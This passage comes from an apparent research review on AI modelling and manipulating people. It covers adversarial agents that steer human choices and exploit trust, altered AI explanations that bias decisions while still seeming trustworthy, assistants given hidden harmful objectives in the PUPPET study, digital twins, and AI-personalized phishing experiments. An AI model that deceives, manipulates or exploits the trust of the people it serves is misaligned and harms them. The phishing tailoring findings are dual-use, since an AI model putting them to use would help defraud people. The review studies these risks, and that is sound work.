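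The adversary worked in a closed loop, choosing each move based on what the player had done so far. It also depended on an accurate imitation of human players. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, drew 73.4% of that algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1% of the human imitation's choices. The adversary trained on the human imitation drew only 55.2% of Q-learning's choices.

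This result didn't require a learned model, however. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) won the competition with a rule they designed by hand, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, and interrupted the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. The idea was that people like regularity and will stay with an option to see a pattern continue. Across 262 players, 69.8% of choices went to the target, almost the same share as in the experiment with the trained adversary.

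Both versions of the winning rule responded to each player's choices. The best schedule fixed in advance, which gave every player the same sequence, did only about five percentage points worse. The rule and the schedule were designed differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of responding to the individual, but it does suggest that most of the effect came from something players have in common. Players did lose rewards, but very few. Under the winning rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned an average of 28 rewards, and the others earned 24.6.

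**Pressing a key or holding back.** In the second task, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession, 90% of them of one kind. They had to press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only where the rare shapes fell in the sequence. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation network on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 new participants. Participants averaged 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. This adversary received no information about how anyone was responding. It mainly moved the rare shapes toward the end, when people make more mistakes, while keeping them spread out enough that people did not become alert. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it doesn't cover the least attentive participants.

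**Investing with a partner.** The third task most resembles a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and decides how much to give to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the partner. The researchers trained the imitation network on data from 232 people whose partner returned random shares. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal. The first played against 209 people and the second against 155.

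Both adversaries moved the results toward their goals. The profit-seeking adversary earned significantly more than a partner who returned random shares. It made large repayments early on, returning up to 75% even to investors who had risked very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Software can therefore learn to build trust and then exploit it just by practicing on an imitation of people. The equalizing adversary also began generously, so high early repayments alone don't indicate bad intentions.

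These experiments are good evidence that a model trained to predict people can be enough to train a program that influences them. They are much weaker evidence about influence outside the laboratory. The tasks were small and repetitive, and the participants were online workers playing for cents. In the choice and investment tasks, the adversary saw every response immediately and controlled every reward. Players had no one to consult and couldn't switch to a different partner. The adversaries also did somewhat worse against people than against the imitations. In the choice task, the share of choices that went to the adversary's target was 76.4% against the imitation and 70% against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the tests may have differed from those in the training data. They also note that an adversary may push people into situations that never arose in the training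 data, where the imitation is unreliable.

### Altering the reasons people see

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin used a model of people to change information instead of rewards. Participants judged whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, counted for or against the recommendation.

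The researchers recorded 272 people making 15 judgments each and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then searched for explanation scores that would make a decision they had chosen as likely as possible, according to the network. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new scores had to support it overall, but they did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

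The hostile version altered explanations to make people's decisions less fair, for example by leading them to rate men as high earners and women as low earners, or to expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. The altered explanations were shown to 310 people, while 603 saw explanations from one of two standard methods. Unfairness rose significantly on one of two measures in the income, reoffending and bias tasks, but the evidence was marginal in the toxicity task. The network predicted decisions least accurately in the bias task, at 65%, yet the statistical evidence for an effect was strongest there. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the point that accuracy at predicting decisions is a poor guide to success at changing them.

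The same method also improved accuracy in three of the four tasks when the researchers altered explanations to encourage people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

People who saw the altered explanations rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as others rated the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, which is a little strong because each participant saw only one type of explanation and couldn't compare the two. The ratings do show that the altered explanations didn't arouse obvious suspicion.

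This study comes closer to ordinary advice than the games do. Participants received the correct answers only during five practice judgments, so the effect didn't depend on constant feedback. The modeling was also less personal, because the network represented participants in general and the researchers fitted each explanation to the case rather than to the reader. The comparison groups all saw ordinary explanations, so it is unclear whether cruder alterations, made without any model of people, would have worked as well.

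### Which conditions for password guessing carry over

Password guessing benefits from huge samples of real choices, an answer that stays fixed, a clear signal of success and repeated tries that take little effort. The task with two squares has some of these advantages, and an attempt to influence someone in ordinary life has fewer.

| Condition | Stolen password file | Choosing between two squares | Message to a real person |
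|---|---|---|---|
| Huge samples of real choices | Holds | Partly holds, with 100 choices from each of several hundred people | Holds for what people write and do, but data on how they respond to a given message is scarce |
| Fixed answer | Holds | Fails, but the changes are regular enough to learn | Fails, especially if the person notices the attempt |
| Clear signal of success | Holds | Holds after every choice | Holds for clicks and payments, but not for beliefs |
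| Cheap repeated tries | Holds | Holds for 100 rounds | Holds across many people, but not against one |

A leaked password directly records the choice an attacker wants to guess. The equivalent for influence would be a record of what each person did after receiving a particular message and what similar people did without it. Athey and colleagues found individual effects hard to estimate even with tens of thousands of students and a single kind of reminder. A company that can test messages on millions of users is in a much better position, and so is a criminal group that sends enough emails to learn from the replies.

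A scammer knows a message has worked when a payment arrives, but failure is harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't reply may have seen through the message, been too busy to read it or never received it. Unlike a wrong password guess, which rules out one password, an unanswered email rules out very little. An attacker who is trying to change a belief may never find out whether the attempt worked.

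**Repeated tries.** An attacker can message another million people at little cost, but each person will tolerate only a few attempts, much as a login page locks after several wrong passwords. A model of the target could weaken this limit by letting the attacker test messages without contacting the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary for up to 900,000 steps against a model of how people behave in the choice task before using it on any real players. Password crackers similarly test guesses on a stolen file, but the file confirms a correct guess with practical certainty, while a model of a person can only estimate how they would respond. The value of such practice therefore depends on how accurately AI can model a particular person.

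**A fixed answer.** This condition fails most clearly, because an attempt to influence someone can change how they respond to the next one. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller who claims to be from her bank is a fraud. If every fraud asks for her login code but only one genuine caller in a hundred does, the request itself raises that chance to about 92%:

(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

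If she refuses, the scammer's later attempts also become harder, because she is now suspicious of the caller and probably of the next one too, and she may warn her family or the bank. By contrast, an account's owner doesn't find out about a wrong password guess unless the site sends a warning.

Games provide some indirect evidence that people adapt to being exploited. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that searched their past moves for patterns and used them to win. The researchers measured randomness by how much a compression program could shorten each student's sequence of moves. During the game, the sequences became statistically indistinguishable from random ones generated by a computer. Telling students in advance how their opponent worked made no further difference, so losing seems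 to have been enough to prompt the change. The analysis excluded 12 of the 111 students who faced this opponent because their sequences had unusual scores.

*Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) reports a similar result between human players. When one player tended to choose the move that beat the opponent's recent favorite, the opponent's later moves became more varied. The study had only nine participants and didn't assign anyone to play in a particular way, so it can't establish that the exploitation caused the change. Competition also doesn't always remove patterns. The players in the physics experiment switched digits too often even against a program that tried to predict them.

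A failed attempt at manipulation warns the target only if the target recognizes it as one. Someone who refuses a scammer's request for money has usually recognized the scam. In the game with two squares, a player who resisted the adversary saw only that a choice had earned nothing. Similarly, a user who ignores a slanted recommendation may have no reason to suspect more than ordinary bad advice, so the software that made it can try again.

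Even when a warning works, its effect may not last. After the game, Wong and colleagues asked the students to produce random sequences again, and the improvement had not carried over. Pressing keys at random is very different from being suspicious of a caller, but if wariness fades in a similar way, an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again later.

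## How well AI can model a particular person

In the game with two squares, the adversary practiced on a model of players in general. To rehearse a scam meant for one person, an attacker would need a model that captures how that person differs from others. Researchers have tested AI on three tasks, each closer to this than the last: inferring facts about a person from text, predicting the person's answers and choices, and predicting how the person will respond to attempts to influence them.

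### Inferring facts from text

People often reveal facts about themselves without stating them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked them to infer the writers' location, income, sex and other attributes. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", which suggests the writer lives in Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it cost roughly a hundredth as much as human investigators. Deleting names from a text does not remove such clues.

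The Reddit writers had no particular reason to hide where they lived. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a harder case, described in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Across 5,060 conversations in which people either hid a fact or told it, human judges were right 53% of the time. The best general-purpose model reached about 57%. An open model, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after further training.

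The human result fits earlier research, cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), in which people detected deception barely more often than chance. The difference between the two AI results resembles Zou and colleagues' finding that general language models guessed passwords poorly until the researchers trained them on real ones. Even the best model was wrong about one conversation in four.

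*Looking Into The Past* (2026) found that a language model became better at spotting deceptive messages in a hidden-role game when it could also read the dialogue that came before them. Older kinds of text classifier did not improve. A person could also use AI to hide deception. The paper on deception competence found that a language model was better than human writers at rewriting lies so that a detector classified them as truthful, although the detector still did better than chance.

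An AI in a conversation can also ask questions, which may be easier than inferring information from what a person says. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes AISI experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems. The players had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if they thought it was an AI. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but the talk doesn't give success rates for people and AI, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

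Details such as a person's city or income can help an attacker write a more believable phishing email, but they are much less useful for predicting what the person will do after reading it.

### How researchers build and score a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's past answers and then answers new questions as that person would. To build one, researchers collect a long survey or interview from the person. They give the model the transcript, or a summary of it, followed by a question the person has also answered but the model hasn't seen. They then compare the model's answer with the person's. The model itself usually stays the same, so one model can imitate thousands of people in turn.

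The usual measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives an example in which a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their AI twin answers 6. The twin is off by one of the scale's six steps, so it scores 5/6, or 83%.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even an excellent model of a person would make mistakes. Researchers therefore ask participants some of the questions again, often two weeks later, and measure how well the two sets of answers agree. They then divide the model's accuracy by this agreement to compare the model with the person's own consistency.

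The best-known collection of this kind is Twin-2K-500, for which Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money, classic experiments in behavioral economics and whether people would buy certain products. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, the basic twins had an average accuracy of 71.7%. Participants' own answers agreed 81.7% of the time on retest, so the twins reached about 88% of the benchmark:

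71.7 ÷ 81.7 ≈ 0.88

Interviews give similar results. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Park and colleagues, who had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to simulate each person. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 83% as well as people matched their own answers when retested, or 86% when the model also had survey answers. By the same measure, the simulations reached 80% on a personality test but only 66% in economic games, which are more relevant to scams because they involve decisions about money.

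### High accuracy without knowing the person

A model can score well with no information about the individual, so a score of 88% doesn't show that a twin has captured most of what makes a person distinctive. In a hypothetical example, 100 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and 60 choose 4, 20 choose 3 and 20 choose 5. A program that answers 4 for everyone can't tell these people apart, but it scores 90%, because 60 of its answers are exactly right and the other 40 are one point off and earn 75% each.

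Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the twins' accuracy comes from this effect. They ran 19 further studies with participants from Twin-2K-500, measured 164 outcomes, and varied how much the model knew about each person. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the results:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (answers drawn at random) | 62.9% |
| The question, with no information about the person | 73.4% |
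| The question and 14 facts such as age and education | 74.6% |
| The question and the person's full survey history | 74.8% |

The twin with the full history beat random answers by 11.9 percentage points, but 10.5 of those points came from what the model already assumed about people in general, without any information about the person. Hundreds of survey answers added only the other 1.4 points. The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.2, which means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people.

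Wang, Hunt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reconstructing 12 behavioral studies with digital twins. The twins could reproduce the average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. The researchers illustrate the difference by imagining that the twins' answers are shuffled, so that each person receives another person's prediction. The overall average and the spread of answers would stay the same, but the predictions would no longer contain any information about individuals. They would still be useful to a market researcher who only wants the average, but not to an attacker who wants to know how one person will react.

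The same problem appears when a model works from ordinary writing instead of survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. The test scores five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, from 1 to 5. As a check, the models also took the test without seeing any posts.

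The posts helped with some traits and some models, but not consistently. For openness to experience, one small model was wrong by an average of 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 points without them. GPT-4's average error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 points with the posts, but its error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of people who scored highest on openness and about 1.1 points for the quarter who scored lowest. Most of the 125 people scored high on this trait, so a model that predicts fairly high openness for everyone will usually be close but will be badly wrong about the people who score low.

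These results come from older models, and three of the four models in the Facebook study were small. Kinzinger and Hartmann used newer models and found more individual information. They built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey that asks each person more than 900 questions a year, then tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. More importantly, the best correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the differences between people.

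Newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the questions probably mattered too. The German twins predicted some survey answers from the rest of the same survey, where many topics are related. A person's job, family and household equipment all help predict how that person spends time and money. Peng and colleagues asked their twins to predict behavior in new experiments, which may have had little to do with the person's history. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried to give twins a better chance by adding a study of political attitudes, where knowing someone's party should clearly help. Newer models and richer information improved some of their measures, but did not reliably make the twins good enough to replace human answers.

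In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) show that selecting the right parts of a person's history can improve a model's predictions. They studied the section of Twin-2K-500 in which participants see 40 products with prices and say whether they would buy each one. Given the full survey history, a small recent model predicted 57% of the answers correctly in one round of the survey and 56% in the next. The researchers then used software to search for the most useful information, using data on 20 people and 20 products. The search identified two tendencies, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and found evidence of them in seven survey questions. Given only this evidence and a rule for applying it, the same model predicted 62% and 63% of the answers correctly in the two rounds for 30 new people and 20 new products.

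Larger models that read the full history did no better than the small model with its seven relevant questions. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 85% of the time, so the improved twin reached about 73% of the retest benchmark. However, a coin toss would be right half of the time on a yes-or-no question. Measured from there, the twin covered only about a third of the distance to people's own consistency:

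(62.3 − 50) ÷ (85 − 50) ≈ 0.35

### Predicting choices from earlier choices

Most twins rely on a general language model trained on text about people, but a model can also be trained on records of what people chose. The largest effort of this kind is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) built by further training an open language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that this training improved its predictions for participants outside the training data, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks and subject areas.

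Like the password leaks, Centaur's training data is large and records actual choices instead of what people say about themselves. But the choices come from laboratory tasks, and most everyday decisions leave no comparable record. Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar criticism of an earlier model by Binz and Schulz in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*. They objected that it learned from simple experiments and had no memory of a particular person's experience, which made it hard to personalize.

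Centaur's developers later expanded the data into a benchmark called Psych-201 and found that telling an ordinary chat model what kind of person to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals. They also found, across several families of models, that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant made its behavior less humanlike. An attacker who simply asks a commercial chatbot to play the target may therefore get a worse imitation than the model's general ability would suggest.

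Chen and colleagues applied the idea of personal memory to phishing. They wanted to use the emails a person had already seen to predict whether that person would judge the next one genuine or phishing. Their data came from an experiment in which 297 people each judged 60 emails. In the 40-email training phase, a quarter, half or three quarters of the emails were phishing, depending on the group.

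The starting point was a theory of decision-making called instance-based learning. It assumes that people judge a new situation by recalling similar ones, and that recent and similar experiences come to mind most easily. Suppose a person remembers calling two emails genuine. One closely resembles the email now on the screen, and calling it genuine was a mistake, which counts as 0. The other is less similar, and the judgment was correct, which counts as 1. If the first memory has an 80% chance of coming to mind (an invented figure), the value of answering "genuine" is:

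0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The model does the same for "phishing" and predicts the answer with the higher value. Chen and colleagues replaced these fixed formulas with neural networks that learned from the data how past experiences affect the next judgment. The most successful was a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained further on participants' histories of emails, answers and results. It imitated individuals better than both the original theory and GPT-3.5, a much more general model that received only the most relevant past emails. The researchers concluded that GPT's built-in knowledge does not always help in modeling one person.

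This work was meant to improve training for people who struggle to recognize phishing, but the same predictions could show an attacker which kinds of phishing email a person tends to miss. The attacker would first need a record of the person's past judgments, which an employer that runs phishing tests may have but a stranger usually doesn't. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for phishing. People reading their own email are usually thinking about something else, so the model may not predict what they do there.

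### Predicting the response to influence

Predicting how someone will respond to persuasion is harder than predicting a survey answer, because the model has to estimate how much the person will change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, and named their dataset PUPPET.

Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They filled in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the question. For the question about investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges and rated the statement again.

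The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In four, the assistant had a hidden objective and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The objective was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the assistant, or meant to benefit the user. In the other two conditions, the assistant had no hidden objective. The assistant had the participant's profile in two of the four conditions with a hidden objective and in one of the two without.

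| Assistant's objective | With the user's profile | Without the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and harmful | Condition 1 | Condition 3 |
| Hidden and beneficial | Condition 2 | Condition 4 |
| None hidden | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

The numbers serve only as labels.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the full conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. They ran the test with and without the participant's profile. The table compares the predicted belief shifts with the real ones.

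| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average error without profile | Average error with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.6 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.9 points | 15.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.6 points | 15.3 points |

Without a profile, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict who would change and in which direction. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in belief shifts. The errors were also large. Participants' ratings moved up or down by an average of just under 16 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have produced an average error of the same size. GPT-4o did slightly better than that, and the other three models did about as well or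 slightly worse.

Profiles did not consistently help. They reduced the average error by 0.7 points at most, and only DeepSeek's correlation rose noticeably. GPT-4o underestimated how far people would move toward the statement, while Llama and Gemini overestimated it.

An attacker would face a harder task than these models did. The models made their predictions after reading the whole conversation, including replies in which participants may have said whether they agreed. An attacker would need to predict a person's response before deciding what to say, and to compare how different messages would affect that person, which this test did not measure.

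The models' predictions correlated best with the real shifts when the assistant had a profile and a harmful objective (GPT-4o reached 0.54), and worst when it had a profile and a beneficial objective (0.18 to 0.34). Shen and colleagues suggest that more obvious tactics make the result easier to predict. This explanation is tentative because the size of the errors did not differ reliably between conditions for three of the four models.

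Software that detects manipulation predicted its effects even less well. The researchers used four existing detection methods to give each conversation nine scores, then compared the scores with how far the participant's belief had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with that movement, and at 0.14 it accounts for about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The detectors may still recognize manipulative language correctly, because how manipulative a message looks doesn't have to match how much it changes someone's belief.

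The ratings came immediately after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether any change in belief lasted. All four models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which might predict better.

Research on quitting smoking gives a more encouraging result for prediction. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30. Each smoker rated 10 messages on five-point scales for the quality of the content and for how well the message would help with a craving and with quitting. The digital twins received a person's characteristics and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three.

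The best twins chose exactly the right rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for cravings and 49% for quitting. No other method exceeded 39%, including language models that knew the person's characteristics but not their earlier ratings. When the researchers grouped the five ratings into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right between 66% and 75% of the time.

Personal information was useful here, probably because it included the person's reactions to similar messages. The profiles in PUPPET contained background and personality but no record of how the person had responded to earlier persuasion attempts. The same difference appeared in password guessing, where someone's old password helped an attacker much more than their name and birthday did.

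The improvement may still be of limited use for choosing messages. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, and seven earlier ratings are enough to reveal this habit. A twin that has learned the habit will predict the next rating well without identifying which message suits the person best. The conventional models in the comparison did not receive the earlier ratings, so the study doesn't show how well a simple average of those ratings would have predicted the next one. The ratings also reflect how helpful a message seemed to the smokers, which is easier to measure than whether it helped them quit.

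### What limits accuracy

Some of the prediction error comes from people's own inconsistency. In the shopping task, participants changed their answer 15% of the time when they saw the same product at the same price again. Even complete information about their general tastes could not predict all of these changes.

Retest agreement is not a strict upper limit, however. Suppose someone would buy a product on 90% of occasions, and each decision is independent of the last. Two of their answers will match with probability:

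0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If a person chooses to buy a product 90% of the time, a model that always predicts a purchase will be right 90% of the time, which is more often than the person's own earlier answer would be. When people answer inconsistently, models therefore have more room to improve than a comparison with the retest benchmark suggests.

A second limit is the lack of relevant data. The typical person in the Facebook study had written fewer than 900 words, but giving the models more of a person's text did not systematically reduce errors. In the German survey, more answers improved the twins, although the last quarter of the information added relatively little. The twins in the shopping task did better with much less information, as long as it was about spending and brands.

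This difference affects who could build a useful model of a target. A stranger searching the web mostly finds facts and posts, while a company whose assistant has advised someone for months may know which suggestions the person accepted or ignored. This information is much closer to the ratings that helped in the smoking study, and it would be hard for an outsider to get.

The third limit is that models fall back on the average person when evidence about an individual is weak. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the twins' answers varied less than people's real answers for 154 of 164 outcomes. Di Cursi and colleagues also found that predictions for people with very high or very low trait scores often stayed near the middle. The clearest exception was GPT-4's assessment of agreeableness, a trait that includes how trusting someone is.

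GPT-4 did much better when the researchers gave it a person's actual personality scores instead of their posts. Its test answers then matched those scores fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that it mainly struggled to infer a person's personality from their writing, and was better at acting on a description of it.

A model can often keep its errors low by predicting the average response, since most people are fairly close to it. But a model that predicts nearly the same response from everyone will also recommend nearly the same message for everyone, so an attacker will gain almost nothing from personalization.

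## Phishing emails written for one recipient

A phishing email only has to look relevant while its recipient decides whether to open a link, so it can succeed without an accurate model of that person. A job title or a research topic may be enough. Software can now find such facts on the web, condense them into a short profile and write a message to suit it. Two experiments have tested systems that do all three steps on real inboxes, and their click rates differ by a factor of five.

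### A field experiment with 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran the larger experiment at a German university, TU Braunschweig. They found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of its 7,741 employees. Of these, 3,310 got an email personalized by AI, 100 got one that a senior security researcher wrote for them individually, and 600 got one of two generic emails. The other 3,731 employees, for whom the researchers found no public information, got a generic email. The researchers adapted one generic email from the university's earlier phishing exercises, and a language model wrote the other.

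| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human expert | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline rates are 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%. The 10.0% rate, for AI personalization, is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. The AI personalization rate is 10.4% as a share of emails delivered.

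The human expert had the same public information as the software, and spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The expert's emails drew more than twice the software's click rate, so the software evidently could have made much better use of that information. The size of the expert's lead is uncertain, because one expert wrote all 99 emails, and their 24 clicks are compatible with a true click rate of about 17% to 34%. The software relied on small open models running on a single graphics card. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models, and today's leading models would probably narrow the gap further.

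A week before the first phishing emails, the university told all employees that an exercise was coming and sent them training material, which probably made them more careful and lowered the rates. The university also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which could have raised them by letting more emails reach people. The bypass may have mattered little, since the university's filtering systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test by the researchers.

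### Comparing people who have public information

According to the paper's abstract, AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate. The paper's more exact figure, 2.74, matches the click rate for all personalized emails, including the human expert's, divided by the rate for all generic ones. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the lead researcher's institute, has "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text.

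All of these ratios compare different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalized email had some public information online, but about 85% of those who received a generic one had none. Some people without a web presence may rarely use their university email, which would make them less likely to click on any message. An appendix to the paper allows a fairer comparison because it reports separately on people who had public information but received a generic email.

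| Email to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Both generic emails together | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |

(The appendix gives 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic emails because it divides these clicks by the 300 emails sent in each group.)

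In this comparison, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, adding 4.5 percentage points. The generic groups were small and produced only 32 clicks in total, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5. Personalization very probably raised the click rate but probably didn't triple it. Against the AI-written generic email alone, the ratio is 1.5, and the data are consistent with no difference.

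Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because the personalized emails also had different topics and apparent senders. The personalization gain is the advantage over the best single message, and Czybik and colleagues tried only two such messages. Two earlier exercises at the same university, both with generic emails, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. A more tempting generic email might have reduced the advantage further.

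### Why people with the richest profiles clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three nearly equal groups by the length of the profile the software wrote about them. The group with the longest profiles clicked half as often as the others, although the researchers had expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails.

| Length of profile | Clicks on AI-personalized emails | Clicks on generic emails |
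|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% of 1,073 | 5.5% of 183 |
| Medium | 12.1% of 1,062 | 6.6% of 181 |
| Long | 6.3% of 1,042 | 5.5% of 183 |

The drop in the first column is far too large to be due to chance. For people with long profiles, personalization added less than one percentage point to the generic rate.

According to the researchers, the final email contained fewer recognizable details when the software had a lot of material, because it paraphrased and drifted off the subject. When it had little material, it repeated the few known facts almost word for word. In support, they report that long profiles were less similar in wording to the collected text than short ones.

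However, their measurements fit the click rates poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical use of words, typical similarity fell from 0.40 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium ones, yet recipients in those two groups clicked almost equally often. The emails reused 18% of the words in short and medium profiles and 17% of the words in long ones. Since 17% of a long profile is probably more words than 18% of a short one, the emails to people with long profiles may have contained more personal material.

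The recipients themselves may also have differed. University staff with a large web presence are probably more often established researchers, who receive many unsolicited invitations and may be quick to spot a dubious one. They clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, which counts against their being more careful in general, but they could still be especially wary of the academic topics that most of the personalized emails used.

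Errors could also explain the result. The software sometimes confused people with similar names, and every extra detail is another chance for a mistake. If, for illustration, each detail had a 5% chance of being false, an email with two details would be error-free about 90% of the time, but an email with eight would be error-free only about 66% of the time. A long profile may also contain padding or a second person's biography instead of more facts about the recipient.

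The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't control how long each person's profile was. A better test would vary how much the software knows about the same person.

### More detail about the same person

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested personalized phishing emails on 180 US workers. Each participant supplied facts about their job, and GPT-4o wrote them eight simulated phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail about that job. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

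| Information the model received | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail made the emails more convincing, although only the fullest level clearly increased the share of participants who would open the link. The same people judged emails at every level, so differences between people can't explain the trend. The facts were accurate because participants supplied them. The results suggest that detailed information doesn't in itself weaken an email, which makes errors and differences between people more likely explanations for the drop in the university experiment. However, the two studies used different models, and the small ones at the university may have been worse at handling a lot of material.

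Participants' comments show how errors could have this effect. A third of their comments about personal details were about details that made an email less believable, usually because they were wrong or vague. One participant rejected an email that asked for lesson plans because they never wrote any. Sometimes a plausible request was less believable because it came by email. Of 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, often because such a request would normally come by telephone or through the company's chat system. An attacker who learns someone's job from a web search may still not know how that person's office communicates.

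These rates reflect stated intentions and are much higher than real click rates. Even when the email mentioned only their employer, participants said they would open the link in nearly a third of their answers. The survey also contained no genuine emails, so it doesn't show how well people would tell phishing emails from genuine ones. The differences between levels are more informative than the rates themselves.

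Greater detail also changed what people did when they would not open the link. Among these responses, reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave this way at work, a well-tailored attack would draw more clicks and give the security team fewer warnings.

There is little field evidence on how the level of personal detail in a phishing email changes its effect. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails tailored to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. Both kinds were more effective than generic emails, but the generic emails came from earlier campaigns, so other changes over time may explain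 some of the difference.

### Why a smaller experiment found a click rate of 54%

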